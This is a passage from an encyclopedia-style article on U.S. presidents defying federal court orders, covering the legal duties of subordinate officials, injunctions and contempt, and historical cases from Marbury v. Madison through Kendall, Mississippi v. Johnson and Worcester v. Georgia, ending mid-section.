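# Presidential defiance of court rulings and how subordinate officials responded

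## What a court order requires of the executive branch

Presidential defiance of a court ruling is the refusal of a president of the United States, or of officials acting on a president's instructions, to obey a federal court order against the government. In the simplest case, a president wants a man kept in prison and a judge orders his release. Whether the man is released depends on the warden, who works for the president but must also answer to the judge, and cannot satisfy both.

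A "subordinate official" is anyone below the president who must carry out, refuse or pass on an order, including cabinet secretaries, soldiers and government lawyers. Courts have usually addressed their orders to these officials rather than to the president since the early republic. The officials' legal duties are fairly settled, but the consequences of disobeying are much less so, because the people who would enforce the order also work for the president.

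### Judgments and opinions

A court that decides a case usually issues a judgment and an opinion. The judgment is the decision that the losing side must obey, for example that a warden must release a prisoner or that an agency owes a certain sum. The opinion explains the judges' reasons and guides later cases. It is less clear whether the losing side must also accept the opinion as a correct account of the law and apply it to people who never sued.

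In *The Judgment Power* (2008), William Baude argued that a judgment binds the president even if the judge misread the law or got the facts wrong. That makes judgments unusual in American government, where the branches can generally correct one another's legal mistakes. Courts can refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, and Congress can impeach a president. But once the appeals are over, nobody outside the courts may reopen a judgment, because the Constitution gave the courts the power to decide the case. In Baude's account, however, a judgment settles only the rights of the parties, and it has no force if the court lacked jurisdiction, meaning the legal authority to decide that dispute between those parties.

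Michael Stokes Paulsen, the most vigorous opponent of the view that presidents must obey court judgments, starts from a premise many lawyers share, that each branch must interpret the Constitution for itself. He reasons that if a president may decline to execute a statute he believes is unconstitutional, he may also decline to execute a judgment he believes is mistaken. Some scholars accept this link but argue that because presidents plainly must obey judgments, they must also defer to the courts' opinions. Baude replies to both sides that a president can interpret the Constitution without having any power to decide lawsuits. On his account, a president must obey a judgment even if he is certain it is wrong, just as a private litigant who is certain the law is on his side must still pay.

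Presidents have mostly acted as Baude's theory says they should. Jefferson, Jackson, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt all embraced some version of "departmentalism", the theory that the president has independent authority to interpret the Constitution. But in *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* (Executive Functions, 2025), the law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that no president had ever defied a Supreme Court judgment. He added that agencies defy lower-court decisions more often than people appreciate.

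The second Trump administration has, at least in words, conceded more to the Supreme Court than its predecessors did. In 2025 Solicitor General John Sauer promised that it would "respect the opinions and the judgments of the Supreme Court", as quoted in Executive Functions' *The Clear Winner in Trump v. CASA*. Richard Nixon's lawyer had hedged when a justice pressed him on a similar point in 1974. Executive Functions' *The Solicitor General Embraces Judicial Supremacy* points out that Sauer had a tactical reason to make the promise. He was asking the Court to stop lower judges from blocking a policy nationwide, and his argument depended on a Supreme Court ruling settling the matter everywhere. The pledge gives no such assurance to district judges, who can rely only on the binding force of their orders.

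### Defiance, evasion, delay and nonacquiescence

Suppose a judge gives a warden until noon on Friday to comply with an order. The warden could fall short of full compliance in several ways, which differ legally.

- Defiance is a knowing refusal to obey an order that binds the person refusing: the warden reads the order, understands it and leaves the cell locked.
- Evasion is conduct that claims to comply while defeating the order's purpose: the warden opens the cell at noon, and guards seize the man again at the gate on the same grounds.
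- Delay postpones compliance: the warden's lawyers tell the judge on Friday that the paperwork needs until Wednesday, and on Wednesday that it needs another week.
- Nonacquiescence means obeying the judgment in the case decided while declining to follow its legal view in others: the warden frees the man and goes on holding forty prisoners whose detention is unlawful for the same reason.

Nonacquiescence is an agency's practice of obeying a court's judgment in the case decided but declining to follow the ruling in other people's cases. This does not violate the judgment, because those people were not parties to the case, and each of them can sue. Judges still dislike the practice. The Internal Revenue Service does it openly, announcing which rulings it will not follow in other taxpayers' cases.

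Delay is harder to classify. An agency that asks for more time and gets it has not disobeyed the court, unless the request was a pretext for evading the order. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, who described a court order against an agency as potentially the start of a long negotiation. The agency comes back, often repeatedly, to say that it needs more latitude. The judge frequently gives way, because he or she does not want to excuse disobedience but is unsure of winning a fight.

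Whether an official has evaded an order depends on his purpose, and he can nearly always point to wording that seemed to permit what he did. Still, Baude and his co-authors cite precedent for holding a litigant in contempt for otherwise lawful acts that frustrate an order the court may be about to make. That precedent could apply to a warden who hurries a prisoner onto a plane while the judge is still hearing argument.

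### Who must obey an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a temporary restraining order is a short emergency version of one. Both have a narrower reach than a statute, which can apply to everyone. In a dispute over an injunction won by TASER International, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2023) explained that an injunction generally reaches only people within the issuing court's jurisdiction who have notice of it.

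Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds each of these people only if they have actual notice of the order, "by personal service or otherwise".

If the prisoner sues the attorney general, the order binds the attorney general as a party, the warden as an employee, and the Justice Department lawyer arguing the case as an attorney. It also binds a charter airline that knows of the order and helps fly the prisoner away, because the airline is acting in concert with them. The order doesn't have to name the warden, since officers and employees are "bound whether named or not", as the appeals judges wrote in *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor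 Relations Board* (1945). A judge also can't bind outsiders just by naming them. In *Harrington v. Colquitt County Board of Education* (1971), the appeals court ruled that a trial judge had gone too far by trying to bind every resident of a Georgia county.

In the notice requirement, the words "or otherwise" mean that a telephone call from a government lawyer can be enough. But a guard on the night shift who has not heard about the order does not violate it by following earlier instructions. Compliance in a large bureaucracy therefore depends heavily on how quickly lawyers pass an order down, and on whether anyone above the guard has a reason to delay it.

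Rule 65(d)(1) gives subordinate officials some protection. It requires the judge to state an injunction's terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. An official who is still unsure can ask the court for clarification. The judge in *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016) confirmed that a court may clarify its injunction to prevent "unwitting contempt".

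Rule 65 contains no exception for an employee whose superior has told him to disobey. *The President's Duty To Obey Court Judgments*, an advocacy brief from the Constitutional Accountability Center, argues that a president may not give such an instruction at all, because a president who could veto judgments would turn the courts into an arm of the executive. Baude would agree wherever the court had jurisdiction. An official persuaded by Paulsen would consider the instruction lawful, so the theoretical dispute could affect whether the warden obeys the court.

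### Obey first, appeal afterwards

A court order can be binding even if it is legally wrong. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), which did not involve a president. On the evening of 10 April 1963, a state judge in Birmingham, Alabama, heard only the city's side and ordered civil rights protesters not to march without a city permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and other Black ministers considered the order unconstitutional and marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking any court to lift it. The judge refused to hear their argument that the order was unlawful and sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

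The Supreme Court upheld the ministers' sentences by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart relied on *Howat v. Kansas* (1922), which held that people must obey an injunction "however erroneous the action of the court may be" until that court or a higher one reverses it. He noted that federal courts follow the same rule, and reasoned that nobody can be judge in his own case, "however exalted his station, however righteous his motives". The sentences were upheld even though the ministers were right about the city's parade ordinance, which the Court held unconstitutional two years later, as the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham* records.

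Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, arguing that people may test a statute by breaking it and then defending themselves in court, and that the ministers had done much the same. They also had no real prospect of a permit. The city's public safety commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, had told their representative that he would "picket you over to the City Jail". Warren feared that a city could copy an unconstitutional ordinance into an injunction and so shield it from challenge. His objection is serious for protesters whose march has to happen on Easter Sunday, but weaker for a government department with lawyers on call.

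A department under a court order can ask for a stay, which suspends the order during an appeal. It applies first to the judge who issued the order, then to the appeals court and finally, in suitable cases, to the Supreme Court. Alyssa McCain Kellar stresses in *No One Is Above the Law* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that disobeying the order in the meantime is no substitute for a stay.

Stewart left some room for exceptions. He stressed that the Alabama court had jurisdiction and its injunction was not "transparently invalid". He also said the case would have been different if the ministers had first challenged the injunction in court and met with "delay or frustration of their constitutional claims".

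Jurisdiction is probably the most useful of these openings for a president. Baude (2015), in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis*, called it "a narrow outlet for lawfully resisting the courts". His example is a federal trial court in California that tries to preside over a president's impeachment trial; its judgment would bind nobody. The outlet stays narrow only if the court really lacks jurisdiction. Government lawyers can dispute jurisdiction in a great many cases, and if their own opinion were enough to release their client, little would remain of the duty to obey. McCain Kellar treats advice of that kind as defiance rather than legal argument.

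### Contempt and the marshals

Contempt of court is the main penalty for disobeying a court order. Civil contempt compels compliance or compensates the person harmed. For example, a judge who has ordered a prisoner's release might fine the warden $1,000 a day until the warden complies. Criminal contempt punishes wilful disobedience that has already happened, so releasing the prisoner late does not cancel the sentence.

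Criminal and civil contempt both work less well against the government than against anyone else. A judge who wants a prosecution for criminal contempt ordinarily refers the matter to the U.S. Attorney, who works for the president. Baude and colleagues note that the judge may appoint a private lawyer if "the interest of justice requires", but that Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh criticised such appointments in 2023. The president can also pardon the offender. With civil contempt, a higher court may back away from the confrontation and leave the trial judge defeated, and judges have seldom used it to impose a penalty on a federal agency.

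Federal courts also depend on the U.S. Marshals Service to make arrests. In the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties* (2020), Congress gave the service the mission to "obey, execute, and enforce all orders" of the federal trial and appeals courts. But under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the service is a bureau of the Justice Department, "under the authority and direction of the Attorney General", and the president appoints the marshals and can remove them. Attorneys general have supervised marshals since 1861, according to the Justice Department's *Organization, Mission and Functions Manual* (2025).

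If a judge orders a marshal to arrest the warden and the attorney general orders the marshal not to, the marshal faces conflicting orders, as the warden does. Congress did not specify which order prevails in either the provision on marshals' duties or the one on the attorney general's authority. The better reading favours the judge, since marshals "shall execute all lawful writs, process, and orders", while the attorney general's authority is a general power of supervision. But that reading does little to help the court if the marshal does not carry out its order.

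Courts have limited alternatives to the marshals. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Criminal Process* acknowledges that a court may appoint another officer to serve criminal process. Attorney General Edward Bates wrote in 1861 that courts had an ancient right to call out ordinary citizens, known as the posse comitatus, to enforce their judgments. Baude and his co-authors doubt that judges can safely rely on that right now.

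The Federal Judicial Center's *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders* describes a 1962 case in Mississippi that showed how much courts depend on the president to enforce their orders. A federal appeals court had ordered the University of Mississippi to admit James Meredith, a Black student. Governor Ross Barnett blocked him in person, and state officials turned him away even when marshals came with him. The court found Barnett in contempt, and Chief Judge Elbert Tuttle then wrote to the Justice Department that the burden now fell on the executive branch. Meredith enrolled only after President Kennedy, who supported the court, sent troops.

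Kennedy was enforcing a judgment against someone else. Whether a president must do that is still debated, according to the Center, and is a separate question from whether the executive must obey a judgment against itself. In either case the courts need help, as Alexander Hamilton conceded in *Federalist* No. 78. He wrote, as quoted by Law & Liberty, that the judiciary depends on "the aid of the executive arm even for the efficacy of its judgments". Gerhardt (2018), in *Presidential Defiance and the Courts*, concluded from three historical cases that a president's defiance tends to last when Congress and the public support it, and to fail when they do not.

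### What a subordinate can do

The official in the middle has a handful of possible responses, with different risks.

- Obey the court. The warden opens the cell. He is safe from contempt and may be out of a job.
- Obey the president. The warden keeps his post, but the order still applies to him personally, and he is betting that the judge will not punish him or that a pardon will follow.
- Refuse and stay. An official who will not carry out the president's instruction, and will not leave either, forces the president to dismiss him or give way. This works best where the act needs that particular official's signature or command.
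- Resign. The official escapes the act, but the keys pass to a deputy, who faces the same choice with less seniority and perhaps less nerve.
- Delay or evade. This avoids an open break with either side and may buy time for an appeal. The prisoner stays locked up meanwhile, and a judge who sees through it can still find contempt.
- Inform the court. Government lawyers are the best placed to do this, because they already have to answer the judge's questions. A lawyer can report that the client has not complied, or correct an earlier statement that turned out to be false.

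Within a single week, a government lawyer might ask the judge for more time, discover that the department used that time to move the prisoner, tell the judge, and lose their job the next morning.

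## Court orders to subordinate officers, 1803–1867

American courts learned to control presidents through their subordinates in a series of fairly small disputes over an undelivered commission, a captured merchant ship, a cargo of cotton and rice, and a mail contractor's account. In each case someone had lost property or a legal right, and the officer responsible was following a president's wishes or claimed to answer only to the president. The judges mostly avoided deciding whether they could command the president and instead asked what the law required of the officer.

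### Marbury's commission

Just before leaving office in 1801, President John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace for the District of Columbia. Adams signed the commission and his secretary of state sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Thomas Jefferson took office. Jefferson's secretary of state, James Madison, withheld it. Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring an official to perform a clear legal duty. When the Court heard *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, the administration sent no one to argue its side.

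Marbury's lawyer, Charles Lee, argued in *Marbury v. Madison* that a secretary of state acts in two capacities. As the president's agent, he answers only to the president, and no court can compel him. As a public officer, he also has duties to the United States and its citizens, which a court can order him to perform. Chief Justice John Marshall adopted much the same distinction. He wrote that when a department head acts for the president on a matter the law leaves to the president's judgment, his acts "are only politically examinable". But when a statute assigns him a specific duty and somebody's rights depend on it, the injured person can go to court.

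Marshall's examples were routine paperwork, and the Circuit Court, District of Columbia, later quoted them at length in *United States ex rel. Stokes et al. v. Kendall* (1837). In one, a 1794 statute ordered the secretary at war to put certain wounded veterans on the pension list, and Marshall thought it absurd that a veteran would have no remedy if the secretary refused. Lawyers call such a duty "ministerial", meaning that the law defines it so exactly that the official has no choice about performing it. The opposite is a discretionary duty, such as conducting diplomacy on the president's instructions. Whether a duty is ministerial depends on the nature of the act, not the officer's rank, so even a secretary of state can have ministerial duties.

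Marshall held that delivering Marbury's commission was a ministerial duty. The appointment was complete once Adams had signed the commission and the secretary of state had sealed it, so Madison had no right to withhold it. But the Court issued no order. The Constitution allows the Supreme Court to hear only a few kinds of cases first, mainly those involving states or foreign ministers, and to hear the rest on appeal. The justices therefore held void the part of a federal statute that let people apply directly to the Court for mandamus against federal officers.

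Madison therefore never had to choose between Jefferson and the Court, and Marbury never got his commission. Marshall had set out when a court could command executive officers, but the case could not test whether they would obey. He also left open which court, if any, could issue the writ that the Supreme Court could not.

### Captain Little's damages

A court could also discourage officers from carrying out unlawful instructions by making them pay damages afterwards. George Little, a naval captain, was held liable for following such an instruction during the undeclared war with France in the late 1790s.

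In February 1799 Congress authorised the seizure of American vessels bound to French ports. The president's orders to naval commanders went further, also covering American vessels sailing from French ports, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Little, commanding the frigate *Boston*, captured the ship *Flying Fish*, which turned out to be neutral property, and brought her into Boston. The trial judge returned ship and cargo but refused damages, because Little had reasonable grounds to suspect that she was American. An appeal court reversed the denial of damages, the Supreme Court recounted. The *Flying Fish* had been coming from a French port, so Little could not lawfully have seized her even if she had been American.

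Marshall admitted in his opinion, reproduced in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*, that he was at first "strongly inclined" to spare an officer who had acted on orders with pure intentions, and to leave the shipowner to claim against the government. His colleagues persuaded him that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass", so Little had to pay the damages himself.

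In 1807 Congress passed a private act to reimburse Little, but later captains could not count on the same help. The rule is hard on naval officers, who risk a court-martial if they disobey an order and a ruinous judgment if they obey it. Little had not defied a court, because none had given him an order before he took the ship. But his case removed a subordinate's simplest excuse, that he was only following the president's orders.

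### A customs collector in Charleston

The first real test of a court order came in 1808, before a judge whom Jefferson had appointed to the Supreme Court. Jefferson had persuaded Congress to impose an embargo on foreign trade. Shipowners evaded it by declaring another American port as their destination and then sailing abroad. In April 1808 Congress authorised collectors, the customs officers in each port, to detain a ship "whenever in their opinions" the voyage was intended to evade the embargo. They could hold the ship until the president decided what to do with it.

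On 6 May the Treasury secretary, Albert Gallatin, wrote to the collector at Charleston, South Carolina, that the president considered unusual shipments of provisions a sufficient reason for detention. Gallatin recommended holding every such cargo bound for a place that did not need it. Charleston's merchants were trying to send their idle ships north, because a wood-boring worm attacked hulls in the harbour each June. One of these ships, the *Resource*, was loaded with cotton for Baltimore, with 140 barrels of rice as ballast. The collector refused her clearance because of the rice.

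The owners went to the federal circuit court, where Justice William Johnson was presiding (Supreme Court justices then also sat as trial judges). According to *Gilchrist v. Collector of Charleston*, the collector told Johnson that he believed the *Resource* really was going to Baltimore and would have let her go if not for Gallatin's letter. This admission lost him the case, because Johnson reasoned that Congress had left the decision to the collector's own opinion and that the president had a say only after the collector had detained a ship. Johnson issued a mandamus ordering the collector to clear her. Johnson later argued that the order had protected the collector's authority by freeing him from a restraint the law did not impose.

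The collector submitted and the ship sailed. But Jefferson referred the matter to his attorney general, Caesar Rodney, who replied in July that Johnson had no power to issue the writ. Congress had never given the circuit courts that power, he argued, and they did not acquire it just because the Supreme Court had declined it in Marbury's case. Rodney also objected to mandamus on principle. A merchant's suit for damages, he said, left the executive free to act and held it responsible for the result, whereas a mandamus took executive authority "out of the hands of the president".

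The letter appeared in the newspapers. Johnson blamed Jefferson for its publication and wrote a long public reply, which was unusual for a sitting justice and which he said he did with extreme reluctance. He considered damages a poor substitute for clearance, since nobody could calculate the value of a lost trading voyage and no collector could afford to pay it. Showing that the court lacked power to intervene did not prove that the president had been right, and Johnson noticed that Rodney had avoided the question of whether Gallatin's instructions were legal.

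The administration still disagreed with Johnson on the law and told port collectors to ignore his opinion in future, according to an introduction to Rodney's letter (OUP, 2013). The collector had cleared the one ship the order covered, so this was nonacquiescence rather than defiance. The policy was fairly effective, because a merchant in another port would have needed his own lawsuit, before a judge who agreed with Johnson, while his cargo sat in the harbour.

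In 1813 the Supreme Court agreed with Rodney about the writ and with Johnson about the president's instructions. In *McIntire v. Wood*, the Court held, in an opinion by Johnson himself, that Congress had not given the circuit courts in the states power to issue a mandamus of this kind. In *Otis v. Bacon*, it held that a collector who had detained a ship after it reached its declared destination could not justify doing so by pointing to Treasury instructions or to the president's confirmation.

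A collector had much less to fear if he was willing to say that he was suspicious. In *Crowell v. McFadon* (1814), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a collector who honestly believed that a ship's voyage was intended to evade the embargo, even if his suspicion was unreasonable. Johnson had already written that if the Charleston collector had simply told the court he was acting on his own judgment under the statute, the court would have had to refuse the writ, and the collector and the president together could easily have "eluded the process of the court". Johnson even suspected that the collector had wanted to lose, or at least wanted a judge to take responsibility for whatever the collector did next.

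### Kendall and the mail contractors

A bookkeeping dispute finally led to an enforceable Supreme Court order to a cabinet-level officer. Postmaster General William Barry had credited extra payments to a partnership usually known as Stockton and Stokes, which carried mail for the Post Office. Amos Kendall, a close adviser of President Andrew Jackson, replaced Barry in 1835, re-examined the account and cancelled credits worth $122,101.46.

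The partners appealed to Congress, which passed a private act on 2 July 1836 authorizing the solicitor of the Treasury, Virgil Maxcy, to decide what they were owed. The act "directed" the postmaster general to credit them with whatever sum Maxcy decided. Maxcy awarded them $161,573.93 after correcting an error. Kendall credited them with $122,101.46, the amount he had cancelled, and withheld the remaining $39,472.47.

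Kendall withheld part of the award because he thought Congress had submitted only the cancelled credits to Maxcy, who had also awarded interest and other claims. He wrote to Jackson that he doubted the partners deserved even a sixth of what he had already paid, but that he would pay the rest as soon as the law required it. Attorney General Benjamin Butler, however, had already agreed with Maxcy about the scope of the act. Jackson declined to settle the matter and referred it to Congress, which he called "the best expounder" of its own laws. The Senate unanimously resolved that Kendall ought to pay in full, but he still refused.

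In May 1837 the partners asked the federal circuit court in Washington for a mandamus, and the court told Kendall to appear on 1 June and explain himself. He sent a letter instead. He doubted that any court could inquire into the official conduct of the president or department heads, who were answerable through impeachment. He also thought that even appearing would compromise the executive's independence. Butler, who had sided with the partners about the money, supported Kendall on this point, advising that the court had no jurisdiction.

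Chief Judge William Cranch and his colleagues declined to consider the letter and ordered Kendall to credit the balance or show cause for refusing. Kendall filed a formal answer with four reasons for "declining obedience", including that it was legally impossible to carry out the order. On 13 July the court issued a final, or peremptory, mandamus. Despite his claims of executive independence, Kendall followed the ordinary route of appeal and took the case to the Supreme Court, which suspended the order in the meantime.

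The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Postmaster General Kendall in March 1838, in *Kendall v. United States ex rel. Stokes*. Kendall's side had argued that he answered only to the president in carrying out the 1836 act, because the Constitution charges the president with taking care that the laws are faithfully executed. Justice Smith Thompson rejected this argument because it would give the president a "dispensing power", a power to excuse officials from obeying statutes, and so let him control the legislation of Congress. Thompson also reasoned that a duty to see that the laws are executed could not imply a power to forbid their execution.

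Thompson claimed only limited power for the courts over the executive branch, and he accepted that many officers have political duties which they perform under the president's direction. But he held that Congress can also give an executive officer a duty of its own choosing, for which the officer answers to the law and not to the president. Kendall's duty was mechanical, since he only had to enter a credit, which Thompson compared to a clerk's entry in the minutes of a court. He did not have to find any money or judge whether the partners deserved it.

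Thompson thought the partners had no other adequate remedy. They had already tried Congress. If the president dismissed Kendall, the next postmaster general might withhold the credit too. A suit for damages might produce a judgment larger than Kendall could pay.

Marbury's case had left open which court could issue the writ. Thompson held that the circuit court in Washington could, because when Congress organised the District of Columbia in 1801 it kept Maryland's common law in force there, including mandamus, and gave the local circuit court wider jurisdiction than the circuit courts in the states. Rodney's objection, which was valid in Charleston, therefore did not apply. Three justices dissented on this point.

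Kendall's case is weaker authority on a direct clash between president and court than its language suggests. Thompson noted that Jackson had never told Kendall to withhold the money or claimed any power to do so. The Court was rejecting an argument made by lawyers, and did not have to address a case in which a president had ordered his postmaster general not to change the ledger.

### What Kendall did next

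On 23 March 1838, eleven days after the ruling, the partners asked Kendall to enter the credit. He declined again, saying that Congress had recently changed the post office law and that an auditor now had custody of the department's books. He also said he had no power to settle claims and no money to pay them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kendall v. Stokes* (1845).

The partners asked the circuit court to hold Kendall in contempt for disobeying the 1837 order. The judges refused because the appeal had superseded that order. On 30 March they issued a new one with a deadline of 3 April. Kendall met the deadline, sending Maxcy's awards to the auditor and writing in his own hand on the back of the writ that the auditor had entered the missing $39,472.47.

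The partners' lawyer, Richard Coxe, again asked the court to hold Kendall in contempt, arguing that Kendall had not certified making the entry himself and had added no interest. The judges unanimously rejected both complaints, according to *United States ex rel. Stockton v. Kendall* (Circuit Court, District of Columbia). The credit was on the books, which was all the writ required, and neither the statute nor the order had mentioned interest. Kendall had obeyed the Court in full, although he had kept the partners waiting more than sixteen months for the balance and paid nothing for the delay.

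Stokes and the other plaintiffs sued Kendall personally in 1839, claiming $100,000, and won $11,000. The jurors added a certificate, reproduced in *Stokes et al. v. Kendall* (Circuit Court, District of Columbia), saying that he had acted only from a desire to do his duty and protect the public interest. They had awarded the money because his acts were illegal and had caused that much damage. Under the reasoning in Captain Little's case, the illegality and the damage might have been enough to make Kendall liable despite his good intentions.

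The Supreme Court overturned the damages award against Kendall in 1845. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Kendall had been exercising judgment about an account in his department's care when he first cancelled the credits, and that an officer who makes an honest mistake in such a matter is not personally liable. Kendall had no discretion over whether to enter Maxcy's award, but the partners had already chosen to enforce that duty by mandamus and could not sue again for the same wrong. Taney added that they could have sued Kendall if he had refused to obey the mandamus.

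Under the two decisions, an officer in Kendall's position could resist quite safely until the appeals were over, but resisting after that was dangerous.

### Why the Court would not enjoin Andrew Johnson

Thompson had written in 1838 that a president exercising his constitutional powers is beyond the reach of the other branches except through impeachment. In April 1867 Mississippi nonetheless asked the Supreme Court for an injunction to stop President Andrew Johnson, and the general commanding its military district, from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts, which put most of the defeated Confederacy under army rule. Johnson had vetoed the acts as unconstitutional and Congress had overridden him, but his attorney general, Henry Stanbery, opposed the suit. Johnson was evidently unwilling to let a court give him orders, even about laws he disliked.

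In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the state's lawyers relied on the Marbury and Kendall cases. They argued that the president's duty was ministerial because Congress had told him what to do, and that a court that could compel a ministerial act could also forbid an unconstitutional one. Chief Justice Salmon Chase disagreed. He reasoned that the president had to choose commanders, give them enough troops and supervise them while they governed, which all required judgment, and he called these duties "executive and political".

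Chase also worried about what would follow an injunction. If Johnson refused to obey, the Court would have no power to enforce its order. If he obeyed, he would be refusing to carry out acts of Congress, and the House of Representatives might impeach him. Chase asked whether the Court would then have to order the Senate not to hold the trial. The Court refused to let Mississippi file its suit. Chase did not decide whether a court could ever order a president to perform a purely ministerial act.

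The enforcement argument is weaker than it seems, because a court has no troops to use against a general or a postmaster general either. A court can fine or imprison a subordinate without removing the head of the government, and a subordinate may be glad of a reason to obey. This makes orders to subordinates more practical, but it does not explain why a president should be legally exempt.

Georgia sued the secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, and two generals instead of the president. In *Georgia v. Stanton* (1868), the Court also dismissed that case, because the state was defending its political existence and not a right of person or property. Suing a subordinate therefore did not help when the judges thought the underlying dispute was political.

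### The rule since 1867

Congress removed the geographical obstacle in 1962. Under the law it passed, 28 U.S.C. § 1361, any federal district court can hear a suit "to compel an officer or employee of the United States" to perform a duty owed to the plaintiff. People challenging the government more often ask for an injunction, but still usually against an official below the president. The steel companies that challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills in 1952 sued his commerce secretary.

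The Supreme Court returned to the question of whether courts can order a president to act in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how officials counted federal employees overseas in the 1990 census, and a lower court had ordered the president and the commerce secretary to correct the figures. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called an injunction against a president "extraordinary" and found it unnecessary to decide whether a court could issue one. She wrote for four justices that an order to the secretary would be enough because the president would probably respect an authoritative ruling.

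The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this approach in *Swan v. Clinton* (1996). President Clinton had removed Robert Swan from the board that regulates credit unions. The judges were reluctant to order Clinton to reinstate him, but they could instead order the agency's officials to treat him as a member. Swan still lost, because the court held that his term had expired and he had no protection from dismissal. In March 2025, a district judge did the same in *Wilcox v. Trump*, directing her order at the chairman of the National Labor Relations Board instead of the president, who had dismissed one of its members. The Supreme Court suspended that order in May 2025 because of questions about the president's power to remove such officers, not the choice of defendant.

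These cases depend on a subordinate of the president being able to provide the remedy by obeying the court. Swan needed an office, a salary and a vote at meetings, all of which were controlled by people other than the president. Someone challenging a pardon or a veto has no such subordinate to sue, because the president performs the act personally.

In the Franklin case, Massachusetts lost part of its challenge because the census statute gave the president the final decision. The commerce secretary only reported figures to him, and he could tell her to revise them before he sent the result to Congress. The Court therefore held that her report was not a final decision that judges could review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under that act. Congress can thus put a decision largely beyond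 this kind of lawsuit, perhaps without meaning to, by assigning it to the president and having a cabinet secretary only advise him.

Discretion causes the same problem now as it did in Charleston. A judge can order an official to decide an application that has been pending for three years, but usually cannot order the official to grant it. If the official then refuses because the president wanted him to, and the statute gives him room to refuse, mandamus will not help the applicant. Even when a duty is clear, it must be assigned to a particular official. When several departments share an operation, each official can say that someone else took the decisive step, as Kendall did with his auditor. Cranch's court responded by repeating the order and giving Kendall four days to comply. The question of whom an order bound became important again in the dispute over the deportation flights of March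 2025.

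## Worcester v. Georgia, 1832

The most famous story of a president defying the Supreme Court concerns Andrew Jackson and two missionaries imprisoned in Georgia. On 3 March 1832 the Court held that Georgia had no right to keep them there. Jackson supposedly answered, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it", and the men stayed in prison for another ten months. He probably never said it, and the Court had not given him an order to disobey. But he evidently did not want to help the Court, and Georgia had good reason to think so.

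### Georgia's licence law

Georgia had wanted Cherokee land for decades. In 1802 the state gave up its western territory to the federal government, which promised in return to extinguish Indian land titles as quickly as possible (Berutti 1992, *The Cherokee Cases*). But federal treaties also guaranteed the Cherokee their territory, and the tribe eventually stopped selling it. After gold was discovered on Cherokee land, Georgia's legislature extended state law over the Cherokee and declared the tribe's own laws void.

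In 1830 Georgia convicted a Cherokee man, George Tassel, of a murder on Cherokee land. Jackson declined to help him, according to Berutti. When the Supreme Court agreed to review the conviction, Georgia refused to accept the Court's writ. The Cherokee then asked the Court for an injunction against Georgia, but in 1831 the justices dismissed the suit because they lacked jurisdiction.

The next case arose from an 1830 Georgia law that required white people living in Cherokee territory to obtain a licence from the governor and swear to support the state's constitution and laws. Anyone who stayed without doing so faced at least four years' hard labour. The law also allowed the governor to raise a guard to protect the gold mines and arrest offenders.

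Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, was preaching and translating the Bible at New Echota with the permission of the Cherokee. In September 1831 a jury in Gwinnett County convicted him, fellow missionary Elizur Butler and nine other men, and the court sentenced them to four years in prison. The nine others accepted pardons. Worcester and Butler refused theirs so that the Cherokee would have a case to take to the Supreme Court.

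Their convictions gave the Court the jurisdiction it had lacked in 1831. The Judiciary Act of 1789, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation* reproduces, let the justices review a state court's final judgment under section 25 if that court had rejected a claim based on a federal treaty or statute.

### The ruling and the mandate

Georgia's governor, Wilson Lumpkin, and its attorney general both received notice of the case, but the state did not accept that the Court had any authority over the matter and sent nobody to argue it. The county court's clerk, John Park, nevertheless answered the federal writ. He copied the trial record, certified it under seal and sent it to Washington, which made the review possible. Justice Henry Baldwin dissented partly because the record had come from a clerk rather than the court itself. Chief Justice Marshall, in *Opinion of the Supreme Court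 of the United States*, replied that the law did not require a judge's signature.

Marshall held that the Cherokee nation was a distinct community with its own territory, where Georgia's laws "can have no force". He relied on federal statutes about dealings with Indian tribes and on the treaties, in which the United States had guaranteed Cherokee land and promised to keep its own citizens from trespassing there. Only the federal government could regulate those dealings, so Georgia's licence law was void and Worcester's conviction had to be reversed. Marshall added that Worcester had been working in Cherokee territory with the president's authority when Georgia seized him, which was awkward for President Jackson because he sympathised with Georgia.

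The Court reversed Worcester's conviction, ended the prosecution and ordered a special mandate sent to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County "to carry this judgment into execution". Butler's mandate, which appears in DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*, went to the same court in much the same words. The justices addressed neither mandate to the president, a marshal or any other federal officer. On 17 March the missionaries' lawyers asked the Georgia court to release them, and it refused.

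### What the Court could do about a refusal

Georgia had lost the case and its court had received the mandate, so the state had a duty to obey. The Constitution also makes federal treaties binding on state judges. But the Supreme Court had few ways to make a state court obey.

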